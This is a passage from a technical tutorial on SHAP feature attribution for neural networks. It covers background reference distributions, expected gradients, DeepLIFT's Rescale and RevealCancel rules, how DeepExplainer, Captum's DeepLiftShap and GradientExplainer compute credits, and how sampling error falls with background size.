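These functions have the same outputs when every feature is zero or one, and averaging over the corners gives all three the same credits. Using the mean input gives each function different credits, because they depend on how the function behaves halfway between the values its features can take. The product's credits are the same in both columns because it is linear in each feature separately and the two features are independent across the four corners.

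The mean input also depends on the scale used for averaging. Incomes of 10,000 and 1,000,000 have a mean of 505,000, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 100,000. A network that takes log-income therefore has a different mean reference from an equivalent network that takes income. The exact Shapley values are the same for both networks if the background set is the two incomes instead of their mean.

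Chen, Lundberg and Lee presented their 2019 version as a fix for using the average input as a baseline, and in 2021 Chen and colleagues called a single average baseline "not the correct approach to explain non-linear models". They instead compute an attribution for each reference and average the results. DeepLIFT's creators had already suggested averaging over several references as a heuristic, so the theorem justified an existing practice.

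"Correct" here means correct for the interventional value function. The mean-input row of the first table still gives an exact attribution of the difference between the output of 1 and the output of 0 at (0.5, 0.5), but few people would ask about that difference when the features are binary. The averaged result is exact only if each single-baseline attribution is exact, which Deep SHAP does not guarantee.

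The same reasoning applies to backgrounds compressed by k-means clustering, which replaces many rows of data with the averages of k clusters, or with the mean input when k = 1. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the background distribution as part of the target quantity. On this view, a random subsample of the training data estimates the attribution for the full training distribution, whereas cluster averages define a different distribution and therefore a different target.

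With k = 2, the four corners can be paired in two ways that score equally on the clustering criterion. Pairing the corners that share a value of x₂ gives the centres (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), and the credits averaged over those centres are (0.75, 0.25). Pairing the corners that share a value of x₁ gives the centres (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), with average credits of (0.375, 0.375).

### Linear models

For a linear model f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, it makes no difference whether we average the attributions or the inputs. Switching feature i from its reference value to its explicand value changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), whichever other features are present, so that is its Shapley value against r. Averaging over the background set gives

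$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar r_i),$$

where r̄ᵢ is the background mean of feature i. This is also the credit against the mean input. Two backgrounds with the same mean give identical attributions, however differently they spread around it and however strongly their features are correlated.

Lundberg and Lee give this formula as Linear SHAP but make a small error by setting the starting value to b. The credits and the starting value add up to f(x) only if the starting value is the output at the mean input, b + w₁r̄₁ + … + w_d r̄_d.

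Using the mean also removes the coding problem that Chen and colleagues found with an all-zeros reference, where the credit for gender depended on whether men were coded as 0 or 1. Swapping the codes reverses the signs of both the weight and the distance from the mean, so the credit stays the same.

The background still matters a great deal. Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021) show this in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* with a model that adds up four inputs. They explain the input (1, 2, 3, 4) twice with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a model's outputs alone. The first background is a single row of zeros, and the second is 100 rows drawn uniformly between 0 and 10.

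| Input value | Credit, zero background | Credit, uniform background | Background mean implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3.85 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 2 | −3.23 | 5.23 |
| 3 | 3 | −2.34 | 5.34 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.93 | 4.93 |

The credits in the second column add up to the output, 10. Those in the third column add up to about −10.35, and adding the starting value of 20.36 gives 10 after rounding. Every credit in the third column is negative, even though all four coefficients are +1. The order by magnitude is also reversed, with the input 4 getting the largest credit against zeros and the smallest against the random rows.

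Geada and colleagues consider the first set more intuitive and say that the second poorly reflects how the model works. They add that choosing zeros required detailed knowledge of the model, which users of real systems rarely have. Their preference for zeros makes sense if the inputs are, say, counts of items in a shopping basket, where 0 means an item is absent. If the inputs are exam marks out of ten, the negative credits are more useful because they correctly show that all four marks are below average.

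### Expected gradients

Users can average integrated gradients over a background distribution in the same way. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call the result expected gradients:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-R_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(R+\alpha(x-R)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

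Erion and colleagues combine the average over references and the average along the line from each reference to the explicand into one expectation. For each sample, they draw a random reference and a random point on its line, take the gradient at that point, and multiply it by the difference between explicand and reference. They then average the samples, which avoids computing the full integral for any one reference. With enough samples, the credits sum to f(x) minus the average output over the background.

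On the two-input network with the four corners as background, integrated gradients gives (2/3, 1/3), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), which average to about (0.417, 0.333). The total is 0.75, the same as for the interventional Shapley value, but the split between the inputs differs, so averaging over references does not remove the difference between the two methods. The mean input is not a safe substitute for averaging either, since integrated gradients against (0.5, 0.5) gives (2/3, 1/3), with a total of 1.

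Erion and colleagues wanted attributions that took little enough computation to use during training. They added a penalty to the training objective that discourages unwanted attribution patterns, such as very different values for neighbouring pixels. Integrated gradients typically takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per explanation, but they found that a single expected-gradients sample per training example was enough, because the noise averages out over many training steps. This doesn't help with explaining a single prediction, because there are no later steps to average over.

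They also compared the two methods on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 scores that measured how a model's output or accuracy changed when they kept or removed the features each method ranked highest. Expected gradients scored higher on 17 of the 18, and they report p = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵. This p-value overstates the evidence because the test treats the 18 scores as independent, although they are variations on one procedure, and because the 17 wins were by between about 0.1% and 7%.

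*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) extends the idea to any method that uses a reference, under the name "expected attribution", and applies it to integrated gradients, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and the Shapley value. It describes normally distributed noise centred on the explicand as a common choice of background. This is a bad choice for a linear model because the background mean is the explicand, so xᵢ − r̄ᵢ is zero and every feature gets zero credit, however wide the noise. In a nonlinear network, attributions computed with this background reflect only the function's nonlinearity around the explicand.

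*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* relates this version of expected gradients to SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of an image. Both methods draw noise for each pixel independently, although neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest this may be why SmoothGrad's maps look smooth. If so, a map may look clean because of the background rather than the network.

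### Features that match some of the references

With a background set, a feature gets no credit against the references that match it, but it can still get credit against the others. If a fraction p of the references have the explicand's value for feature i, its credit is (1 − p) times its average credit against the rest. This is why being male gets only 0.05 in the removals firm, where 90% of the references are male. The dark pixels in the CIFAR-10 study recovered their credit because few training images are dark in the same places. They would have lost most of it again with a background made up mostly of night scenes that were dark there too.

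Averaging also creates a new way for a feature to get zero credit. Suppose a linear model gives income a weight of 1, the applicant's income is 5, and the two references have incomes of 0 and 10. The credits are +5 and −5, which average to zero even though income matters in both comparisons. The decomposition already produces the individual attributions, so a user who keeps them can easily report their spread as well as their mean.

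### Choosing what to average over

Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether averaging has "simply postponed the problem", since the user must now choose a distribution instead of a single input. To a large extent it has. The removals firm again shows how much depends on the choice. Merrick and Taly compute the applicant's credits under three distributions that earlier methods had used:

| Distribution of references | Male | Lifter |
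|---|---|---|
| The actual population | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the population | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Drawing the features separately makes 5% of the references women who are good lifters, although the population contains none. Making all combinations equally likely raises the share of women from a tenth to a half, and being male then gets as much credit as lifting. The last row matches the four-corner result because this hiring model is an AND. Merrick and Taly find this result the most intuitive of the three, but warn that with realistic features a uniform distribution may draw heavily on odd regions of the input space that have little to do with the question.

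Sturmfels and colleagues see the training data as a natural reference set for a supervised network. If the user doesn't know a pixel's value, assuming that it follows the training distribution is more reasonable than assuming that it is 0. Averaging over constant colours has no such rationale, because nothing determines which colours to include.

*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes expected gradients for giving every reference the same weight, regardless of its relevance to the input, and proposes weights that depend on the input. The decomposition shows that reweighting the references is the same as choosing another background distribution, provided the weights sum to one. Choosing the weights separately for each explicand therefore gives each one its own background, and the starting value varies between explicands. Two applicants with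 the same score could then have different totals to explain, so their credits would not be directly comparable.

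## How DeepExplainer computes attributions from a small background set

DeepExplainer is the part of the shap library that runs Deep SHAP, which averages approximate attributions over a background set. The approximation comes from DeepLIFT, which Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje published in 2017. DeepLIFT runs the network only on the explicand and the reference, then computes all the attributions in one backward pass, rather than running the network on a mixed input for every group of features.

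### Differences, multipliers and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT compares the two runs at every point in the network. If some unit has the value t for the explicand and t⁰ for the reference, its difference from reference is Δt = t − t⁰. The aim is to divide the difference at the output among the differences at the inputs. If input i gets credit C for a change Δt, its multiplier is the credit per unit of its own change:

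$$m_{x_i\to t}=\frac{C_{x_i\to t}}{\Delta x_i}.$$

Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as gradients. If the input affects t through hidden units h₁, h₂ and so on, the chain rule is

$$m_{x_i\to t}=\sum_j m_{x_i\to h_j}\,m_{h_j\to t}.$$

So the method needs only a multiplier for each individual step. For a weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, the change in z is the sum of the terms wᵢΔxᵢ, and the multiplier for input i is its weight wᵢ. For a nonlinear unit y = g(z), the Rescale rule uses the ratio of the two changes:

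$$m_{z\to y}=\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z}.$$

This ratio is the average slope of g between the reference and the explicand, unlike a gradient, which is the slope at one point. When Δz is almost zero, software uses the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by zero.

The two-input network from earlier sections, max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2), has one weighted sum and one nonlinear unit. The function max(0, z) is known as a ReLU. For the explicand (1, 1), z = 1 and the output is 1. Against the reference (0, 0), z⁰ = −2 and the output is 0, so Δz = 3, Δy = 1 and the ReLU's multiplier is 1/3. Multiplying by the weights gives 2/3 and 1/3 for the two inputs. Both inputs change by 1, so these are also their credits. The other three corners work the same way:

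| Reference | Δz | Δy | ReLU multiplier | Rescale credits | Exact Shapley credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 (the gradient) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.417, 0.333 | 0.375, 0.375 |

Only the first row is wrong. In the second and third rows, only one input differs from the reference, so there is no credit to divide between inputs.

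The Rescale rule gives the same credits as integrated gradients did in the previous section. A single unit's average slope along the straight line from reference to explicand is Δy/Δz, so the two methods agree for any network with one hidden layer and a linear output. They can differ when nonlinear units feed into other nonlinear units.

### The algorithm in steps

These steps follow an older copy of SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, the code for networks built in the TensorFlow library. The copy predates version 0.45.0 of March 2024. For a background set of n reference inputs:

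1. Run the model on all n references and store the mean output.
2. Copy the explicand n times and stack the copies on top of the references. This makes a batch of 2n rows in which every copy has a reference as its partner.
3. Run the batch forward through the network. At each layer, the top half holds the values for the explicand and the bottom half holds those for the references, so subtracting one half from the other gives the differences.
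4. Choose an output and pass multipliers backward from it. The code does this by temporarily replacing TensorFlow's gradient functions. Linear operations keep their ordinary gradient, and nonlinear ones such as ReLU use the Rescale rule.
5. For each pair, multiply the multipliers that arrive at the input by the input differences x − r.
6. Average the n resulting sets of credits.

Step 5 has to come before step 6. In the two-input network, averaging the multipliers over the four corners first and then multiplying by the difference from the mean input would give attributions of about 0.71 and 0.35, which add up to 1.06 instead of the 0.75 to be explained.

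The current SHAP library's documentation describes the same averaging over background samples and the same total to explain. It refers to approximating "conditional expectations", but the algorithm targets the interventional value function, because it pairs the explicand with every reference, whether or not the two share any feature values.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to n, according to the documentation. The older code also repeats the calculation for every explicand and every output, so explaining one photograph with a 1,000-class network and 100 references requires processing 100,000 pairs. The ranked_outputs option limits the calculation to the top few classes, and choosing five reduces the total to 500 pairs.

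### A different background for each explicand

Usually the user supplies one background set, and DeepExplainer compares every explicand with it. The older TensorFlow code also accepts, in place of the set, a function that takes each explicand and returns references for that explicand alone. A geneticist could use this to compare each DNA sequence with shuffled copies of itself. The option seems to go back to SHAP 0.26.0, whose release notes list a "dynamic reference value in DeepExplainer" and credit the GitHub user AvantiShri.

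The code then has no single mean output to store, so it leaves the starting value empty. To report that value, users have to run the model on each explicand's references and average the outputs. The additivity check in that version also needs the stored mean, so users have to switch the check off. The current documentation describes the background only as data and doesn't mention a function, so users should test the option on their installed version before relying on it.

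### What the additivity check can detect

After computing the credits, DeepExplainer by default checks that they sum to the model's output at the explicand minus the stored mean output. If the discrepancy is too large, it stops with an error. The PyTorch version of DeepExplainer gained this check only in SHAP 0.43.0, released in October 2023, according to SHAP's *Releases* page.

The check is good at finding operations that the software handles wrongly. Suppose the two-input network's ReLU had no rule of its own and the code used its ordinary gradient. For the reference (0, 0), that gradient is 1 at the explicand, which would give credits of 2 and 1, and 0 at the reference, which would give credits of 0 and 0. Neither pair adds up to 1, so the check would fail.

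The additivity check can't detect errors in how the Rescale rule divides credit among the inputs, because each step of DeepLIFT preserves the total however badly the rule divides it. The terms wᵢΔxᵢ add up to Δz, and multiplying each by Δy/Δz gives credits that add up to Δy. In the two-input network, 0.417 + 0.333 and 0.375 + 0.375 both equal 0.75, and attributions of 0.75 and 0 would also pass.

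The older TensorFlow code allows a remainder of up to 0.01 whatever the scale of the output, which is rather crude. If a class has a probability of 0.004 for the explicand and 0.001 on average over the background, credits that were all zero would pass. A model that predicts house prices in dollars could fail through rounding alone, since 32-bit floating-point numbers near 300,000 are about 0.03 apart. The code's error message includes advice to compare the remainder with the scale of the outputs. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a fix for "tight tolerances" in an additivity check in version 0.47.1 but don't name the explainer, so the current threshold may be different.

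The check also tests only the average over the background. If the credits are 0.2 too high against one reference and 0.2 too low against another, the errors cancel and the check passes.

### One group, two groups

The Rescale rule's error comes from how it handles several changes arriving at the same unit. Suppose the inputs to a unit y = g(z) change z by the amounts c₁, c₂, …, c_k, which add up to Δz. The Shapley value would average over every order in which these changes could arrive. The Rescale rule lets them all arrive together, as one group. One group has only one possible order, so it gets the whole of Δy, and the rule then divides that among the members in proportion to their size:

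$$\text{credit}_i=\frac{c_i}{\Delta z}\,\Delta y .$$

The rule is exact for the unit if g is linear over all the values of z that the mixed inputs produce, if only one of the changes is nonzero, or if the changes are all equal. The last case explains why the rule gets max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) right but not max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2). The two functions have the same outputs at the four corners, so their exact credits there are also the same.

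The Rescale rule's error can be very large. The function max(0, 99x₁ + x₂ − 99) again has the same outputs at the corners. Against (0, 0), the exact credits are still 1/2 each because the output is 0 until both inputs are on, but the Rescale rule gives 0.99 and 0.01. The rule can also rank the inputs in the wrong order. With a background of three copies of (0, 0) and one of (1, 0), the exact credits are 0.375 and 0.625, but the Rescale rule gives about 0.74 and 0.26.

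DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, uses two groups. It puts the changes that raise z in one group, with total Δ⁺, and those that lower z in another, with total Δ⁻. It then applies the two-player Shapley formula to the groups. The positive group's credit is

$$\Delta y^{+}=\tfrac12\bigl[g(z^0+\Delta^{+})-g(z^0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[g(z^0+\Delta^{+}+\Delta^{-})-g(z^0+\Delta^{-})\bigr],$$

and the negative group's credit has the same form with the signs exchanged. Within each group the rule still shares credit in proportion to size.

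This helps, for example, when a network computes the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), as x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). The output is 0 for the reference (0, 0) and 1 for the explicand (2, 1), and replacing either of the explicand's inputs with 0 returns it to 0. Each input's exact Shapley value is therefore 1/2.

x₁ changes the ReLU's input z by +2, and x₂ changes it by −1. The ReLU's output rises from 0 to 1, so the Rescale multiplier is 1 and the two inputs get credits of +2 and −1 for the hidden unit. The network subtracts that unit from x₁, so x₁'s final attribution is 2 − 2 = 0 and x₂'s is 1.

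RevealCancel gives the positive group ½(2 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1.5 and the negative group ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 2) = −0.5. After the subtraction, the attributions are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, both of which are exact.

RevealCancel needs only two more evaluations of g per unit, but it doesn't change the attributions for the original two-input network against (0, 0). Both inputs raise z there, so they fall in the same group and still get 2/3 and 1/3. Giving every input its own group would make the unit's credits exact, but it would require up to 2^k evaluations for a unit with k inputs.

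DeepExplainer doesn't offer RevealCancel for ReLU units in the older TensorFlow code. It does use the exact two-player formula for operations with two varying inputs, such as a product, quotient, maximum or minimum. The README for SHAP 0.54.1 calls these "Shapley equations". DeepExplainer therefore gives the exact credits of 1/2 and 1/2 if the user writes the last example with TensorFlow's built-in minimum, but 0 and 1 if the user writes the same function with a ReLU. Unlike exact Shapley values, DeepExplainer's credits can change with how a function is written, even when it computes the same thing.

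### Errors between layers

Even exact credits at every unit would not guarantee exact credits for the whole network. Consider two ReLUs in sequence:

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = max(0, h + x₁ − 1).

With inputs of 0 or 1, y is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the exact credits for (1, 1) against (0, 0) are 1/2 each. At the second ReLU, h and x₁ each change the sum by 1 and both are necessary for a positive output, so their exact credits are also 1/2 each. At the first ReLU, the exact credits for h are split equally between x₁ and x₂. But combining these credits with the chain rule gives x₁ 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and x₂ only 1/4.

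The second ReLU's calculation allows h to be present while x₁ is absent, which can't happen in the network because h is 0 whenever x₁ is 0. The Rescale rule gives the same 3/4 and 1/4, and RevealCancel would too, since none of the changes is negative. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, so it differs from DeepLIFT on this network.

Adding references doesn't remove either kind of error. DeepExplainer computes a biased attribution for each reference, so a larger background set only makes the average of those biased attributions more precise. The documentation's suggestion of 100 or 1,000 background samples addresses only sampling error.

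Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, which Marco Ancona, Cengiz Öztireli and Markus Gross introduced in 2019, approximates the Shapley value more closely. It passes a mean and a variance through the network instead of a single number. These describe the values a unit would take if a random group of features of a given size were present. For each feature and group size, the method compares the output with and without the feature, then averages the differences over the sizes. In the two-input network, there is only one possible group of each size, so the method needs no approximation and gives each input a credit of 1/2 against (0, 0).

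Ancona and colleagues reported that their method approximates Shapley values significantly better than existing attribution methods do. This is evidence that the Rescale rule's error matters in trained networks, not just small constructed ones, but it doesn't show how large the error is in a particular network. The method also needs much more computation. With d features and d group sizes, a full calculation takes d² passes for each reference, which is about 615,000 for a 28 × 28 image. Averaging over a background set would multiply that by the number of references in the set.

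A user can roughly estimate DeepExplainer's error on their own network by comparing its attributions with sampling estimates of the Shapley values for a few explicands, using the same background set for both. If the sampling estimates have converged and the two methods still disagree, the disagreement comes from DeepLIFT's approximation rather than the choice of references.

### Captum's DeepLiftShap and shap's GradientExplainer

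Captum, Meta's library of attribution methods for PyTorch, has its own version of Deep SHAP called DeepLiftShap. It also pairs every explicand with every reference, applies the Rescale rule and averages the credits. According to the documentation, a later release will support RevealCancel.

The older DeepExplainer code takes one explicand at a time, while DeepLiftShap puts all explicand-reference pairs in one batch. For 50 explicands and 100 references, DeepExplainer runs 50 batches of 200 rows and DeepLiftShap runs one batch of 10,000. A user who runs out of memory can pass in fewer explicands at a time.

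DeepLiftShap also accepts a function as the background, but it calls the function once with the whole batch of explicands and then compares every explicand with all the references the function returns. To use different references for each explicand, the user has to explain the explicands one at a time. DeepLiftShap requires at least two references. The separate DeepLift class handles a single reference, and it uses all zeros if the user doesn't supply one. This default is easy to miss and has all the problems of a zero reference.

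DeepLiftShap can return the discrepancy in the total for every input-reference pair, instead of checking it automatically. This is more informative than DeepExplainer's check because errors against different references can't cancel out, but the user has to request and inspect the values.

GradientExplainer, also in the shap library, estimates expected gradients. For each sample, it picks one random reference and one random point on the line between that reference and the input being explained. It uses 200 samples by default, according to its documentation, so an explanation can use at most a fifth of a background set of 1,000 inputs.

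Random sampling makes the results noisy. For the two-input network with the four corners as the background, the credits converge to the same 0.417 and 0.333 that DeepExplainer gives. With 200 independent draws, however, the standard error of the first credit is about 0.06, which is larger than the 0.04 difference between the Rescale credit and the exact Shapley value. The total has a standard error of about 0.07, so it will usually differ from 0.75 by a few hundredths. Fixing the random seed makes the results repeatable but does not reduce the noise. Increasing the number of samples does reduce it, and an option to return variances shows how large it is.

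| | DeepExplainer | DeepLiftShap | GradientExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| References per explicand | The whole background set | The whole background set | Random draws, 200 by default |
| How it handles a ReLU | Rescale rule | Rescale rule | Gradients at random points on the line |
| Repeating the run | Same credits | Same credits | Different credits unless the seed is fixed |
| Test of the total | Automatic, on the average | On request, for each pair | No option in the documented interface |

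GradientExplainer is slower than DeepExplainer, according to the shap README, but it needs only ordinary gradients, not a special rule for each kind of layer. This makes it a reasonable fallback when DeepExplainer fails its additivity check.

### Layers that cause trouble

DeepLIFT requires a suitable multiplier for every nonlinear operation, so whether it works on a given network depends on the library, the version and sometimes how the user wrote the network.

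The older TensorFlow version of DeepExplainer works on elementary operations, such as sums, products and exponentials. It can still handle a layer without a rule if the layer is built from operations that have one. The PyTorch version works on modules, the objects from which users usually assemble a network, so it may miss a ReLU written as a plain function call rather than as a module. In the pull request that proposed this design, gabrieltseng describes modules as a coarser unit than PyTorch's own record of operations. PyTorch support is still labeled "preliminary" in the README for version 0.54.1.

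Since version 0.44.0, the release notes have recorded additions for the SELU activation function and for PyTorch's Identity and Flatten layers. The notes up to 0.52.0 list no new DeepExplainer rules for three common components of transformers, the networks behind modern language models:

- attention, which multiplies matrices that both depend on the input
- layer normalisation, which rescales each example by the mean and standard deviation of its own values
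- GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU

The notes for the SHAP 0.53.0 pre-release mention only the removal of outdated TensorFlow warnings from DeepExplainer. Missing entries don't prove that these components fail, but users should not assume that they work.

Layer normalisation is easy to confuse with batch normalisation, but it is nonlinear because it divides by a standard deviation recalculated for each input. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed means and standard deviations, so it is linear and its ordinary gradient is correct.

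Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, have caused problems in both SHAP and Captum. According to a GitHub pull request, one DeepExplainer failure occurred because DeepExplainer did not capture operations that TensorFlow ran immediately instead of building a graph first. The contributor reported a possible problem with a test of an LSTM, a common recurrent layer, and later could not say when the work would be finished. Captum can't access the sigmoid and tanh units inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM, GRU and RNN layers, so its documentation suggests building custom versions of these layers from parts it can access.

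Captum has rules for GELU, several other activation functions and products of two varying matrices. It has none for layer normalisation or for SiLU, an activation function that multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid. It can also raise an error if a network reuses a module, as many networks do with a single ReLU module. Creating a separate module for each use avoids the error without changing what the network computes.

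Errors are harder to notice with softmax, because the credits can add up correctly and still be badly divided. A softmax layer turns a network's raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, with logits (0, 0) at the reference and (1, −1) at the explicand. The probability of the first class rises from 0.50 to 0.88. Raising the first logit by 1 has the same effect on this probability as lowering the second by 1, so the exact Shapley value of each logit is 0.19.

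In Captum, the result depends on how the network calls softmax. If softmax is a module, the rule passes all 0.38 to the first logit. If it is a function call, Captum first subtracts the larger logit from both, a standard step that prevents numerical overflow. The logits become (0, 0) and (0, −2), so all 0.38 goes to the second. The older TensorFlow code in shap does the same subtraction, with the same result.

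The network is the same in both cases, and both totals are correct, but features that raise the first logit get all the credit in one case and none in the other. Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids this problem, although the attributions then explain a different quantity, since a logit can rise while its class becomes less probable.

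## How many reference inputs are enough

Suppose a training set has 30,000 rows and a user wants attributions averaged over all of them. To save computation, most users pass the explainer a smaller background set. They can draw rows at random, but then the attributions depend partly on which rows are drawn. They can also summarise the data, for example with cluster averages, but this can change the quantity being estimated. Rerunning the explainer with a new background will reveal the error from random draws, but not a change in the quantity being estimated.

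### How fast sampling error falls

The interventional attribution is an average of single-baseline attributions, so it behaves like any other average. If a feature's credit has standard deviation σ across the background distribution, its average over N independent references has

$$\text{variance}=\frac{\sigma^2}{N},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

According to SHAP's documentation for DeepExplainer, 100 background samples give a good estimate of the expected values and 1,000 give a very good one. The documentation advises against using the whole training set because the variance falls only as "roughly 1/sqrt(N)", where N is the number of samples. The variance actually falls as 1/N, and 1/sqrt(N) is the rate for the standard error. Larger backgrounds are therefore more useful than the documented rate implies, since going from 100 to 1,000 samples divides the standard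 error by 3.2 rather than 1.8.

Whether 100 references are enough depends on σ, the standard deviation of the credit across references. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rule of thumb that 100 random points yield a relative error of 10% and 10,000 yield 1%. This works when σ is about as large as the average credit. For example, DeepExplainer's first credit in the two-input network averages 0.417 over the four corners, with a standard deviation of 0.43, so 100 references give a standard error of 0.043, or about 10% of the average.

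The rule fails badly when large positive and negative credits cancel. Merrick and Taly explain a tree-based model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. With 100 random references, the hour of the day gets a credit of −10 (95% confidence interval −36 to 15). With the full test set as references, the interval is 0.0 to 5.1, so the first estimate probably had the wrong sign and was several times too large in magnitude. The hour of the day has the largest absolute credit against more than 60% of individual references, but those credits average to nearly zero.

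The first interval implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals across references, while the average credit is about 2.6. Achieving a relative error of 10% would therefore take around 250,000 references.

### Redrawing the background for DeepExplainer

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured sampling error in DeepExplainer itself. They used 44,918 admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and 3,958 of those admissions ended in death. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 70% of the admissions to predict the probability of death from measurements such as age, blood pressure and platelet count. They then explained its predictions for the other 13,476.

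At each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random background sets from the training data and repeated all the explanations with each one. For every admission, they calculated the variance of each feature's absolute credit across the 100 repeats, then summed these variances over the admissions. They also ranked the features by total absolute credit and compared the rankings from every pair of repeats.

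| References | Variance, age | Variance, systolic pressure | Variance, heart rate | Ranking agreement (BLEU) | Ranking agreement (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 153.31 | 271.31 | 26.71 | 0.432 | 0.868 |
| 500 | 22.16 | 44.27 | 8.85 | 0.557 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 11.21 | 24.13 | 5.20 | 0.644 | 0.924 |

Dividing by 13,476 makes the variances easier to interpret. For age, the typical standard deviation for one patient is about 0.11 with 100 references and 0.03 with 1,000. An error of 0.11 is very large because the output is a probability and only 9% of admissions ended in death.

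We can also use the variances to check the documented rate. Their sum over all 21 features falls by a factor of 12.8 between 100 and 1,000 references, which is closer to the factor of 10 expected if variance is proportional to 1/N than to the 3.2 expected if it is proportional to 1/√N. For individual features, the factor ranges from 5 for heart rate to 23 for sodium. Some scatter is expected because all the admissions share the same 100 background sets, so one unusual set affects every explanation made with it.

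Both measures of ranking agreement split the rankings into quarters. The BLEU score, adapted from machine translation, is based on the fraction of neighbouring feature pairs that appear in the same order in the same quarter of both rankings. It is the average of the fourth roots of these fractions across the four quarters. Taking the fourth root raises the score (a fraction of 1/16 becomes 1/2), so a score of 0.644 means that at most 64% of the neighbouring pairs match, and perhaps far fewer. The Jaccard score ignores order and measures how many features the two rankings share in each quarter.

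So with 100 references, most features are in the right part of the ranking, but their exact order still changes even with 1,000. These rankings cover the whole set of admissions, and a ranking for a single patient is probably less stable.

Both scores are higher in the top and bottom quarters than in the middle, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important features more reliably than the rest. Part of this pattern may come from the measure. Features in the middle quarters can leave their quarter by moving up or down, but those in the top or bottom quarter can leave in only one direction, so the middle would look less stable even if every feature were equally noisy.

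Yuan and colleagues recommend using as large a background as is practical, up to the whole training set. They acknowledge that they tested one network on one dataset and did not determine an optimal size.

### When the top feature changes

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* examines individual explanations from Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP, which both need only the model's outputs, on several kinds of model. Each case gets five explanations, each with a different background set of 100 references, which makes ten pairs of runs to compare. The table shows how often the two runs in a pair disagreed about the most important feature for Kernel SHAP on FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data.

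| Dataset | Features | Cases explained | Disagreement, random draws | Disagreement, distribution compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 42.9% | 32.0% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 4.4% | 4.9% |

Distribution compression is a way of choosing a more representative sample, which a later part of this section explains.

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, a lender who ran the explainer twice with random backgrounds would often get two different main reasons for the same score. The attributions changed very little between runs. A plausible explanation is that many are small and close together, so slight changes can reorder them. Confident predictions on this dataset sometimes had less stable rankings than uncertain ones.

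For one rejected applicant in the German Credit data, the model predicted a 94% probability of bad credit risk. Over five runs, the attribution to the number of existing loans ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from second to eleventh. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features were each in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

These rates don't transfer directly to DeepExplainer. Kernel SHAP normally adds randomness beyond the background draws because it evaluates only a sample of the possible feature groups, whereas DeepExplainer uses the same backward pass every time. The German Credit result includes this added randomness because 16 features form 65,536 groups, and the explainer evaluated at most 1,024 of them. Give Me Some Credit has only 10 features, which form 1,024 groups, so the explainer could cover them all. The 42.9% therefore seems to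 come from the background draws.

Results with the full training set as the background support this reading. On Diabetes, where the explainer also covered every group, disagreement about the top three features fell to about zero. On German Credit, about 9–13% of pairs still disagreed for the two neural networks, even though every run used the same 790 references.

Even without feature-group sampling, DeepExplainer's rate could be higher or lower than Kernel SHAP's. For each reference, its Rescale rule gives different credits than Kernel SHAP does, so the spread of the credits and the gaps between features also differ.

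Larger backgrounds make the top features more consistent, but the improvement is slow. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the number of random references from 100 to 1,600 cut the standard error to a quarter and reduced from 49% to 19% the share of pairs in which the set of top three features differed.

### Summaries by k-means

Explaining a prediction with many references can take a lot of computation, and Merrick and Taly noted in 2019 that the Kernel SHAP software warned users who passed more than 100. Users often stay below such a limit by replacing the rows with k-means cluster averages. In the version tested in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, the software then rounds each feature to the nearest value in the data, but the resulting row may still combine values that never occur together.

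For a linear model, the attributions depend on the background only through its mean, so the summary doesn't change them if each centre is weighted in proportion to its cluster's size, apart from a small error introduced by rounding the centres. In a nonlinear network the attributions can change, as they did when two centres replaced the four corners of the two-input network.

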